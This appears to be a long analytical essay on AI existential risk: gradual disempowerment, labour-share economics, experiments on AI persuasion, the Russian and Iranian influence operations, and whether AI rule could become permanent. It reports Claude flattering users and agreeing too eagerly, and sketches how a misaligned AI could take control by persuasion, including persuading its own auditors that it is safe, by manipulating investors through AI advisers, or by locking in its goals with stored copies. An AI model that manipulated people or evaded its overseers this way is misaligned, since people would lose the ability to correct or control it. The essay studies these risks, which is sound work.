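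Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes of gradual disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may even grow richer, but they have less and less say. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction. Gradual disempowerment could therefore be lethal, and only the relative form, if it becomes permanent, matches the running example. Sienicki and Sienicki note that not every dependence leads to either outcome.

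### How a share can vanish while nobody gets poorer

Some arithmetic shows how relative disempowerment could happen in a booming economy. Suppose that people receive 60 per cent of all income, that their income then stays the same after inflation, and that the economy grows by 20 per cent a year. Their share after *t* years is

0.60 ÷ 1.2ᵗ

After ten years the economy is about six times its original size and the human share is just under 10 per cent. After twenty years the economy is 38 times its original size and the human share is about 1.6 per cent, though nobody is poorer than at the start. Even if people's incomes rose by 3 per cent a year, making them 80 per cent richer by the end, their share would fall to 2.8 per cent.

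The result depends heavily on the growth rate:

| Growth per year | Size of economy after 20 years | Human share, if human income stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.8 times | 33% |
| 13% | 12 times | 5.2% |
| 20% | 38 times | 1.6% |
| 30% | 190 times | 0.3% |

Economists disagree about which row is realistic. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects "weak links" to delay the large gains. Production depends on every task being done well, so even if machines do most tasks very well, the tasks left to people limit output. Growth speeds up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of tasks. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) fits a model of this idea to American data. According to Bayesian Investor's blog post on that work, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth in the model's fastest scenario reaches 13 per cent by 2040.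 The blogger expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, and therefore expects growth of at least 30 per cent by then. A steady 20 per cent for two decades is well above the economists' fastest case, though some informed people would find it low.

A small share matters because firms produce for whoever has money. If people account for 1.6 per cent of income, even a boycott that all of them joined would cost most firms very little. People might still control their own lives, since many countries earn less than 1.6 per cent of the world's income and govern themselves well. But such a country can't decide where the world economy goes, and that is the influence humanity as a whole stands to lose.

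The example also assumes that the price of necessities stays level relative to people's incomes. If AI-run firms bid up the price of land and electricity faster than general inflation, the same income would buy less of what people need to live, and relative disempowerment would start to become absolute.

### What economic models say about labour's share

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) derives a result similar to the example's from a model of the whole economy. Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He divides work into bottlenecks, such as producing food and energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, which need not. Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary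 work to themselves, but only because it pays too little to be worth the computing power.

In the simplest version of the model, every kind of work is a bottleneck, and in the long run

output = A × (Q + H)

Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace all human work, and A is the output from each unit of computing power. Workers together earn A × H, so their share of income is H ÷ (Q + H). Because H stays fixed while Q grows, labour's share falls towards zero, as in the arithmetic example, although total wages don't fall.

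The model doesn't predict when any of this would happen. Restrepo puts the brain's computing power at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that of the world's machines at about 10²¹. Eight billion brains would total at least 8 × 10²⁴, so on his figures humanity still has thousands of times as much computing power as its machines. His result depends on how far machine computing power might eventually grow, and he cites a long-run estimate of 10⁵⁴ operations a second.

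Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't lose. If total wages fell below their old level, some workers could set up a zone without advanced AI, produce what they used to produce, and earn what they used to earn. The argument holds if labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs land or energy, it has to compete for them with the AI economy, and wages may fall. He replies that wages and rents together would still rise, but workers who own no land could still be worse off. Particular groups of workers can also lose suddenly during the transition, when a machine takes over the last task that only they could do.

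*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes instead that machines can never do one essential physical task. If output combines mental work, with weight 1 − β, and physical work, with weight β, by multiplying them in the standard Cobb–Douglas form, labour's share of income then settles at β instead of zero. With a β of 0.3, workers would go on receiving 30 per cent of all income however large the economy became, and strikes would still do economic damage. But this result requires a task that machines can never do at any price, and a different formula for combining the two kinds of work could give a different share.

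A falling labour share does not reliably indicate hardship. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that labour's share in twelve industrialised economies is above the level that would maximise wages, so if markets are competitive, a technology that reduced the share would be expected to raise pay. If the share fell because monopolies had grown stronger, wages would fall too. People who judge their position by their pay may therefore miss gradual disempowerment while labour's share shrinks.

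Current statistics are also largely inconclusive. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) calls the evidence mixed on whether AI displacement shows up in aggregate data yet, and notes earlier work that traced much of the measured rise in capital's share of income to housing and higher profit margins.

### Ownership, votes and law

In the example, workers earn 60 per cent of income, and the other 40 per cent also goes to people, because they own the land, buildings and shares. In Restrepo's model, the income that labour loses goes to the owners of computing power, who could be people too. He suggests taxing that income to pay for a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns. Wages could then shrink to almost nothing while humans still received all of the income. This is a serious objection to the income-share example, which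 describes total human income only if people get none of the growth.

Christiano answers that people can own something without controlling it. In his first scenario, investors hold shares in ever more profitable companies and sometimes try to use the money to change the world, but their AI advisers manipulate them into believing that they have succeeded. The investors legally own the income, but the advisers control where it goes.

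Kulveit and colleagues add a historical case from the writer Beren Millidge. England's landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This shows that old wealth may not keep its influence when growth is fast. But the entrepreneurs were people who owned the new machines, so it's less clear what the case implies for people who own the data centres. If a few such owners kept real control, the result would be a human oligarchy, not the loss of control by all of humanity that is at issue here.

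People would also keep the vote. The rentier-state comparison suggests that a government that doesn't need their taxes may stop listening to them. Norway is an exception, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway's judges, police officers and tax inspectors are people, and Kulveit and colleagues have in mind a state that has replaced most such workers with AI. Its politicians would still make the decisions in name, but they would rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, for drafting them, and for explaining existing law.

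Law protects people only as long as someone enforces it against the powerful. Human officials use discretion and can refuse orders they think unlawful. If AI systems wrote, interpreted and enforced much of the law, a citizen with a complaint might need one AI system to understand the rules and another to check the answer. Oversight boards would have the same difficulty.

None of this proves that ownership, votes and law would fail. They are real sources of power, and they work well today. The drift account holds only if they stop working while they still exist. The practical test is whether shareholders, voters or courts could order an AI system removed and have the order carried out.

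### What people have delegated so far

Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025 that people had handed only a small part of the economy's decisions to algorithms, which recommended products, traded shares and managed logistics. They noted that lawyers were using AI to draft contracts and analyse documents, and treated AI-written legislation and AI-made court judgments as possible later developments.

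People can now delegate personal tasks to an AI agent, such as answering messages or shopping. This gives the agent real authority, because it acts in the user's name and spends the user's money, but the user can take that authority back at any time. Delegating official decisions is more serious, because the people affected didn't choose the system and can't simply stop using it. But an official who can reject an AI system's recommendation still holds the power to decide, at least until rejecting it takes more time or expertise than anyone in the office has.

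Relying on AI advice isn't necessarily harmful. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, distinguishes deference from what it calls situational disempowerment. Deference becomes disempowering when it leaves people with a distorted view of reality, or with value judgments or actions that aren't really their own. The study also explains how competition could make such cases add up. If teams of people and AI systems produce work faster and better than people alone, their way of working will spread, even if the work reflects human values less well.

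There is evidence that people delegate to AI, and some evidence that delegation can go wrong. The drift account also depends on people being unable to reverse that delegation without unbearable losses. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures that would come closer to testing this, including the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount of money those systems spend unsupervised. A record of organisations that tried to take work back from AI, and of what they lost in the attempt, would also help.

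### Gradual harm that ends in collapse

Some other accounts of slow AI catastrophe resemble gradual disempowerment but end differently. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts decisive risk, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe, with accumulative risk. In the accumulative case, many smaller harms from AI weaken society over the years until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

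Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake media have ruined public debate, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow the blackouts, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that societies have collapsed before without ending humanity, but she thinks a local failure could spread everywhere in today's tightly connected world, as COVID-19 did.

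This scenario gives only limited support to the reply to the weapons objection. It shows that a catastrophe can have causes that no list of weapons would include. But it ends in war and the breakdown of essential services, which would presumably kill a great many people, and a careful critic could file much of it under existing rows. It's a mistake to count accumulative risk as non-lethal disempowerment just because both are slow.

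In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) considers how AI could contribute to a polycrisis, a set of harms that make one another worse. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent has unlimited ambitions, but argues that AI could still weaken society's ability to deal with problems. Inequality could cause unrest, repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, rich people could shield themselves from the damage and so do little about it, and disinformation could prevent agreement on what to do.

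He sees three ways for this to become an existential catastrophe. Power could become extremely concentrated in a few human hands. Control could pass to AI systems that compete on behalf of narrow groups or pursue imperfect measures such as GDP, with nobody directing the overall outcome. Or AI systems could deliberately take over. A takeover of today's society would require a system that was both extremely capable and strongly power-seeking. If people had already handed most decisions to AI, much less capable systems could take over, and they would risk less by trying. Gradually handing over decisions can therefore make deliberate takeover more likely, so a forecaster who estimates the two risks separately and adds them as if they were unrelated will get the wrong total.

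### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), a detailed criticism of the gradual accounts, Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe societies that slide towards disaster without serious opposition. He says their feedback loops all make matters worse, and he finds none in which people see what is happening, object to it and force a change.

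Jedlička draws on past resistance to new technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, and some activists have tried to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data. Jedlička expects more such resistance, since AI now threatens skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. He can also imagine a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on AI, and open conflict between them and AI's opponents.

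He also doubts that the drift would be global. The European Union has stricter AI law and a stronger tradition of protecting workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over how companies use the technology. The same AI systems could therefore have quite different effects in each place. The expectation of superhuman AI could also set off an upheaval before the technology arrives, changing how it develops or stopping it altogether. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity".

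The criticism is partly unfair. Christiano's 2019 scenario includes populist pushes for reform and states that "really put on the brakes". He expected the reforms to be badly aimed and the cautious states to fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and answer that groups that resist may lose out to groups that don't, and that the strongest economies could end up in the countries where people have the least say. So differences between countries might not protect anyone for long, unless the cautious countries are strong enough to set terms for the others.

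A stronger reply is that past revolts are mainly a guide to the early years, when employers and governments still depend on people. The writers' strike put pressure on the studios because the studios needed writers, and protesters can bring down a government when its soldiers won't fire on them. On the drift account, AI removes these sources of pressure. The Luddites had little lasting effect even though employers still needed workers, as Jedlička concedes in general terms.

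Still, he has found a real gap. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why resistance might fail, but they don't show that it would fail everywhere, as "global and permanent" disempowerment requires. The gap should lower anyone's confidence in a peaceful transition to a world where people are comfortable but powerless. Some of that probability should move to futures in which people keep control, and some to futures in which the struggle over AI turns violent. A weapon-based estimate might well include the deaths in those violent futures.

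Jedlička does not rule out the slide. He allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that people could permanently lose control while living in peace with AI. A late revolt's chances would depend largely on how much of the army and police was still human.

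## Tracing the persuasive route to control

A revolt against AI systems needs people who want one and can organise it. If AI systems could keep enough people content, or keep the discontented apart, they might never face one. According to Bales, a power-seeking system might prefer this to force because people under attack would probably try to shut it down, with help from any AI systems they still controlled, so an attack would carry serious risks even for the stronger side. He mentions economic pressure and social manipulation as alternatives. He also warns that they make the case for expecting disempowerment harder to argue, because anyone making it must then explain how peaceful dealings would cost people their power.

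### What persuasion would have to achieve

AI systems would need enough officials, owners and voters to keep cooperating and the rest of the population to stay unorganised, but they wouldn't have to convert everyone.

The shipping company's directors can still vote to switch off the system that runs the fleet. Suppose four of the seven want to do it. The system has to change only one of their minds to survive the vote. If each of the four has a 10 per cent chance of changing sides, independently of the others, the system survives about a third of the time. But the directors can vote again next year, and the system has to survive every vote to keep running.

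A whole country is harder to persuade, but a persuader who wants things to stay as they are has an advantage, because it only needs people not to act. Suppose 60 per cent of citizens want human officials back in the ministries, but the persuader has convinced most of them that hardly anyone agrees. Few will risk a strike, even though they still want the officials back.

### What the experiments found

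Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue one side, and rated it again. Across setups, opinion moved an average of 9.4 points further than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. For a setup that combined the most persuasive features, the researchers estimated a shift of 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

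A shift of 10 points doesn't mean that 10 per cent of people changed sides, because someone who moves from 30 to 40 still disagrees with the statement.

The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point. A model's size mattered less than its later training. The researchers predicted that ten times as much computing power in training would add about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. With extra training of this kind, a small open model matched or beat one of those versions, so persuasive AI may not stay limited to a few organizations.

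Fact-checking found 81 per cent of the models' claims accurate overall, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent when the researchers told it to argue from information. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. Another model became no more persuasive when told to fabricate information.

People might hold firmer views about candidates than about policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had models argue for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. A fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. The conversations lasted only three to five rounds, but according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, they moved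 voters in all three countries towards the candidate they liked less. The effects were larger than is usual for video advertising, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. However, the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

These studies did not show whether a skilled person could do as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders, all of whom could win cash prizes. The table gives the shift in opinion on the same 100-point scale, relative to a chat about a neutral topic.

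| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation, and for the coached round they could practise against the AI that had beaten them. The AI's advantage seems to have been volume, since it wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Participants' sense that a persuader had lied was almost uncorrelated with the share of false claims in the conversation.

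The effects faded, though. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Persuasion gives control only if people act on it, and the evidence on action is mixed. In the same study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7, but neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to give about four and a half months later. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) studied nearly 15,000 people and found that AI raised the rate of signing real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. They found no evidence that the effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. Opinion surveys may therefore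 overstate or understate what AI can get people to do.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

An AI system that wanted a lasting effect would have to keep talking to people. Suppose that each conversation adds *s* points and that a fraction *r* of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. After many conversations, the effect just after each one approaches

s ÷ (1 − r)

If each monthly conversation adds 10 points and 40 per cent of the effect survives until the next, roughly the rate that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in 2025, the effect eventually peaks at about 17 points after each conversation and falls to about 7 before the next. More frequent conversations would raise the peak, as would any part of the effect that never fades. But the formula assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful because people who have come to agree have less room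 to move.

Velez (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested repeated persuasion directly. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion had little effect. Velez suggests that everyday use may offer few opportunities to persuade. He argues that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies because a chatbot can't force its users into a political debate.

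This is the best evidence against a takeover through chatbot persuasion, and it should count for more than the larger effects in paid surveys. But it covers only one policy over eight weeks, and the chatbot discussed that policy only when people brought it up. An AI system that wrote a minister's briefings could bring up a subject unprompted.

### The Russian and Iranian campaigns

People already use AI in covert attempts to influence politics. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes a Russian campaign and an Iranian one that both used ChatGPT. Researchers rate the reach of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and most of those that OpenAI tracks score 1 or 2. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson 2026) reports that the Russian campaign scored 5 and the Iranian one 4. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation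 that ran on borrowed reputations* describes another operation built around a fake institute, which had only modest reach, at the low end of 3.

The Russian operators worked mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. During protests in Bolivia, they released a fake recording of a water-company employee saying that the government was about to cut off the water in La Paz, and the government had to deny it. They also claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), at least one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a member of the European Parliament proposed banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

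The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles on the US-Iran conflict in about a dozen outlets. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, notes that one outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, but the campaign's own social media comments attracted little attention.

High scores on this scale show that a story spread, but not how many people believed it. AI also played a smaller part than the headlines suggest. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, sometimes taking credit for events they hadn't caused. AI-made fakes were a minority of their work. OpenAI thought both campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI, except that AI made some of the work easier.

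The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre under an invented leader, Mia Clark, and hired people in Latin America who did most of its research. OpenAI's evidence suggests that these employees worked in good faith and did not know who employed them. An AI system trying to take over could use the same arrangement to get people to work for it, without changing their political opinions.

### What people ask of Claude

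*Who's in Charge?* looks at ordinary conversations, unlike the persuasion experiments, in which someone has told the AI to argue a case. Its researchers, some of them at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. AI classifiers filtered out irrelevant conversations and then rated the rest, so the researchers didn't read users' messages themselves.

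They looked mainly for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe form was the potential for false beliefs, found in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Milder cases were more common, and their frequency varied by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

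The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, they found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 per cent, signs that the user had acted against their own values. Some users sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once. "It wasn't me" was a typical comment.

These rates are low, and for a claim about humanity losing control, who introduced the belief matters more than how often this happened. Claude rarely invented a falsehood and persuaded people of it. Much more often, users brought a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves and Claude agreed too eagerly. Flattering a million users will shift their beliefs in many different directions. That could do real harm, but it doesn't give an AI system a way to steer society towards a goal of its own.

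The study gives some reasons to expect the problem to persist. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more positively than average, so a company that trained its models only to please users might encourage more of them. In a separate test, a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged such responses. Moderate and severe cases also became more common in conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't identify the cause, but people may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have been leaving ratings.

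The study can't show how much influence people have lost over society. It covers only one company's chatbot, Claude, and the study's classifiers make mistakes. It also examines each conversation separately, so it can't follow a person who relies on Claude more each month. It probably misses some harm too, because people who regret a decision may never come back to say so.

### From shifted opinions to control

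On this evidence, persuasion alone looks too weak to produce permanent control. A shift of two points after several months could decide a close election, but it couldn't keep a population compliant for generations.

Persuaders also have rivals, who can use the same technology to argue for human control. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) think that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists against richer opponents. People might also learn to dismiss arguments that come from AI. The researchers allow for this, but note that labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't so far made them less persuasive. More distrust might not help either, because people who stopped believing recordings, articles and strangers online would resist AI propaganda better but would also find it harder to trust a stranger who invites them to a protest.

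The stronger argument for this route is that people may come to depend on AI for most of the information and advice they act on. The experiments changed only one conversation per participant. Participants then went back to their newspapers, friends and colleagues, which may be partly why the effects faded. Nobody has tested what happens when nearly all of a person's sources lean the same way.

An adviser can influence a decision by choosing which options are considered, without having to win an argument. Suppose a minister asks how to improve the tax office, and an AI system offers three plans, all of which keep AI in charge. The minister chooses freely among them. An older official might have suggested a fourth plan that put people back in charge, but she retired and nobody replaced her. Hackenburg and colleagues observe that people's exposure to online content varies far more than the persuasiveness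 of that content, so exposure can matter more in mass persuasion. People who depend on AI advice would be exposed to it every day.

They also point out that equal access to persuasive AI wouldn't remove the imbalance, since the companies that supply the models could decide which positions the models argue for. If misaligned models made that choice instead, they would have the same leverage over both sides. A narrower danger is that a misaligned system might persuade the people who audit it that it is safe. That would take far less persuasion than winning an election, and it resembles the case of the seven directors.

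The dependence argument assumes that AI advisers from rival developers would lean the same way on whether people should keep control, which none of these studies tests. If they didn't, a minister could ask two systems and compare the answers. People can also check some advice against its results. Citizens will notice if the tax office loses their money, whatever an AI system tells them, but they are much less likely to notice that their country could have been better run. Company policies and laws on manipulation might also preserve some independence.

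Persuasion therefore seems more plausible as an aid to the economic and political routes than as a separate route. People who depend on AI for work they can no longer do themselves have fewer ways to check its advice, and persuasion matters most at the few moments when they could still reverse that dependence. A forecaster shouldn't simply add a separate figure for persuasion to the chance of gradual disempowerment. Some loss of influence may involve no persuader at all, as in the cultural drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

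### Shaping what people want

Persuasion is also hard to classify. AI systems could steer civilisation by shaping people's beliefs and preferences while humans kept every formal power, and Bales doesn't count this as disenfranchisement.

In a variant of the running example, the AI-run ministries obey the ministers whom voters elect. If voters elected a party that promised to remove the AI systems, it could remove them. But voters learn nearly everything they know about politics from those systems, and they never elect such a party. A forecaster who asks only whether an order to remove the systems would succeed has to answer yes, and will record no loss of control.

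Influencing what people want isn't enough to count as control, since parents and teachers do that too. It matters whether people can still discover that they were wrong and change course. Regret is an unreliable test of whether they can. In *Who's in Charge?*, most users who had adopted distorted beliefs kept them and expressed no regret, and some thanked Claude. It is more useful to ask whether good evidence against the AI systems would reach people through a channel those systems don't control, and whether enough people could then act on it together.

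If the answer to both is permanently no, people have lost in practice what the elections were supposed to protect. One could reasonably extend "disempowerment" to cover this case or keep Bales's narrower usage. Either usage leaves open whether the outcome is an existential catastrophe, since Bostrom's and Ord's definitions both allow for catastrophes that people choose. But a forecaster who uses the narrower sense should count these futures separately, because a question about who holds formal power won't cover them.

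## Judging whether the loss would be permanent

People have lost control of their own affairs many times and later won it back. If they won it back from AI, even after 500 years, almost all of the future would still lie ahead. AI rule is an existential catastrophe, and not just a long tyranny, only if recovery is very unlikely. Nobody living through it could be certain of that, as Greaves points out, but a forecaster can still ask how likely recovery would be.

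Some writers treat permanence as part of what a takeover means. AISafety.info's *Defeat may be irreversibly catastrophic* contrasts a takeover with a pandemic or a nuclear war, which strikes once and leaves the survivors free to rebuild. An AI system that had taken over would still be there, pursuing its own ends, and the article concludes that it would keep control permanently. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought with much the same view of superintelligence.

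The contrast is real, but most dictators have also wanted to stay in power, and wanting power isn't enough to keep it. By Sienicki and Sienicki's better standard, anyone who claims the loss is permanent has to explain why every realistic way to recover would stay closed, because failing to recover by some date doesn't show that people never will.

### Why AI rule might last

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that rulers have never been able to set the future's course permanently because they die, can't choose the next generation's values, and can't build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. He thinks technology could remove all three limits. He accepts that history has been in constant flux so far, but thinks it could still settle, as a roulette ball does.

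MacAskill's first mechanism comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. Suppose a government dominates the world and wants to enforce a constitution for ever. It builds an AGI with that goal and gives it command of robot police and soldiers, which also stop anyone from building forces loyal to something else. The government stores copies of the AGI in many places so no single attack can destroy it. The AGIs that do the daily work will change as they learn, so the government periodically reloads the original to check that they still hold the original goal. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

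In this version people choose the goal, but an AI system that had seized power could follow the same steps with its own goal in place of the constitution.

Such a regime would also need no successor. MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s, or trained an AI to imitate him closely, and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He thinks that regime could have lasted indefinitely without outside interference. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, makes the more modest point that a regime could secure permanent loyalty more easily from AI supporters than from human ones.

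Surveillance is the mechanism people mention most, and part of it needs no new technology. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different kinds of government and finds that features such as mass data integration help repress people before they act, even when the AI isn't especially accurate or advanced. It's less clear that watching everyone makes a regime last longer, and the economist Bryan Caplan doubts it in *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). After Stalin, the Soviet state kept a whole country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The people who could bring it down were secret sceptics inside the party, and Caplan thought that only something like a brain scan would expose them. If officials were AIs, comparing them with stored originals might expose the sceptics among them.

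Gradual disempowerment may involve no ruler and no single goal to copy, so none of this applies directly to it. Its permanence would have to come from people's loss of skills and bargaining power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a self-reinforcing dependence in which people need more AI to keep up once AI-run operations set the pace. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that workers displaced by earlier technologies eventually found new roles, but workers displaced by AI might not, because it can do so many kinds of work.

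Lost skills by themselves look recoverable. Forty years after the shipping company's planners retire, nobody of working age has ever planned a route, but people could relearn the trade from records, slowly and expensively, if the ships kept running meanwhile. Lost bargaining power is the bigger obstacle, because people who can't withhold anything can't pause the rest of the economy while they learn.

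### How human regimes have ended

Caplan uses George Orwell's list, in *1984*, of four ways a ruling group can fall: outsiders conquer it, it governs so badly that the masses revolt, a strong and discontented middle group forms beneath it, or it loses confidence in itself. Of the three large totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century, only the Nazi one fell to conquest, and Hitler had faced no serious opposition at home. Misgovernment didn't bring down the other two. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and it loosened later, when conditions were better, because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it. Caplan concludes that succession was the weak point, though he admits that there are very few cases to go on.

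Figures on other dictatorships seem to contradict him. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in place a year later in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent when the leader left in another way, such as through a coup or civil war (ScienceBlog, *When dictators die, stability reigns*). Coups followed in the same year in 6 per cent of cases, compared with 32 per cent after other exits (Good Authority). Frantz told Meduza (2023) that even where power centred on one man, the regime outlived him about 80 per cent of the time.

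But a regime can survive and still change its behaviour. The Communist Party kept power for 38 years after Stalin's death, yet under Khrushchev it killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. A ruler's death seldom frees anyone at once, but a regime's goals may shift over several successions, and exact copying would remove that chance.

Revolts and coups depend on the people who carry the weapons. Lawfare's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* notes that coups became rarer partly because military regimes, whose rulers are usually replaced by coup, fell from 38 per cent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 to under 10 per cent afterwards. Similarly, a regime with no human officers can't suffer an officers' coup, and a crowd facing robots has no soldiers to win over. MacAskill expects that rulers will eventually be able to choose the preferences of each new generation,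 in which case nobody would want to revolt.

Other countries have threatened regimes by conquering them and by being better places to live. Officials who travelled abroad could see that freer countries were richer and happier, and many lost faith in their own system. A state can close its borders, as North Korea has, but then it learns nothing from the rest of the world and falls behind its rivals. A world government would have no freer countries for its officials to visit and no rivals to fall behind, so it could stagnate safely. Caplan observes that "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than avoiding only the changes that threaten the regime.

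He gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He lowered that to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if only one remains. These are one economist's guesses about human governments, and a thousand years isn't permanent. But the 250-fold gap shows how much he thought the risk depended on whether there were free people outside the regime, and there would be none if all of humanity had lost control.

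Rulers also fall through their own mistakes. *Democracy by Mistake* (2020) describes democratisation as a loss that rulers, given their initial advantage, should have been able to prevent. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, co-written by the economist Konstantin Sonin, observes that many dictatorships end up making disastrous decisions, such as Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union. MacAskill expects AI rulers to forecast better and blunder less. Human dictators err partly because their subordinates are afraid to report bad news, and copies of a single AI system might have no such fear. But the copies would all have the same blind spots, so no adviser would catch an error that the original couldn't see. Of the ways human rulers lose power, a serious mistake seems the hardest to rule out for AI rulers.

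### What could still reverse it

One objection to permanence is that an AI ruler might fail to pass its goals on to its successors. It can copy itself exactly, but a copy is no more capable than the original. To improve, it has to build a new system and make sure that system shares its goals. Misaligned AI gets into power only because its makers failed at the same task. The AI could avoid this risk by not improving, but that is safe only if it has no rivals. Exact copying therefore supports permanence best when one system, or one closely united group, already controls everything.

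The danger to the ruler would probably be greatest early on. MacAskill argues that once a civilisation has discovered nearly every possible technology, new inventions will stop threatening those in power, and there would then be little reason to build better successors.

Writers disagree about whether one system would ever control everything. Caplan thought modern communications would spread any breakthrough before its discoverers could use it to dominate the world. MacAskill expects an AI-driven surge in research to turn even a small lead into a decisive one. He also points out that the outcome could soon become fixed even if rivals remain. If defence becomes much easier than attack, as he thinks it may between star systems, several AI powers could each hold their share indefinitely.

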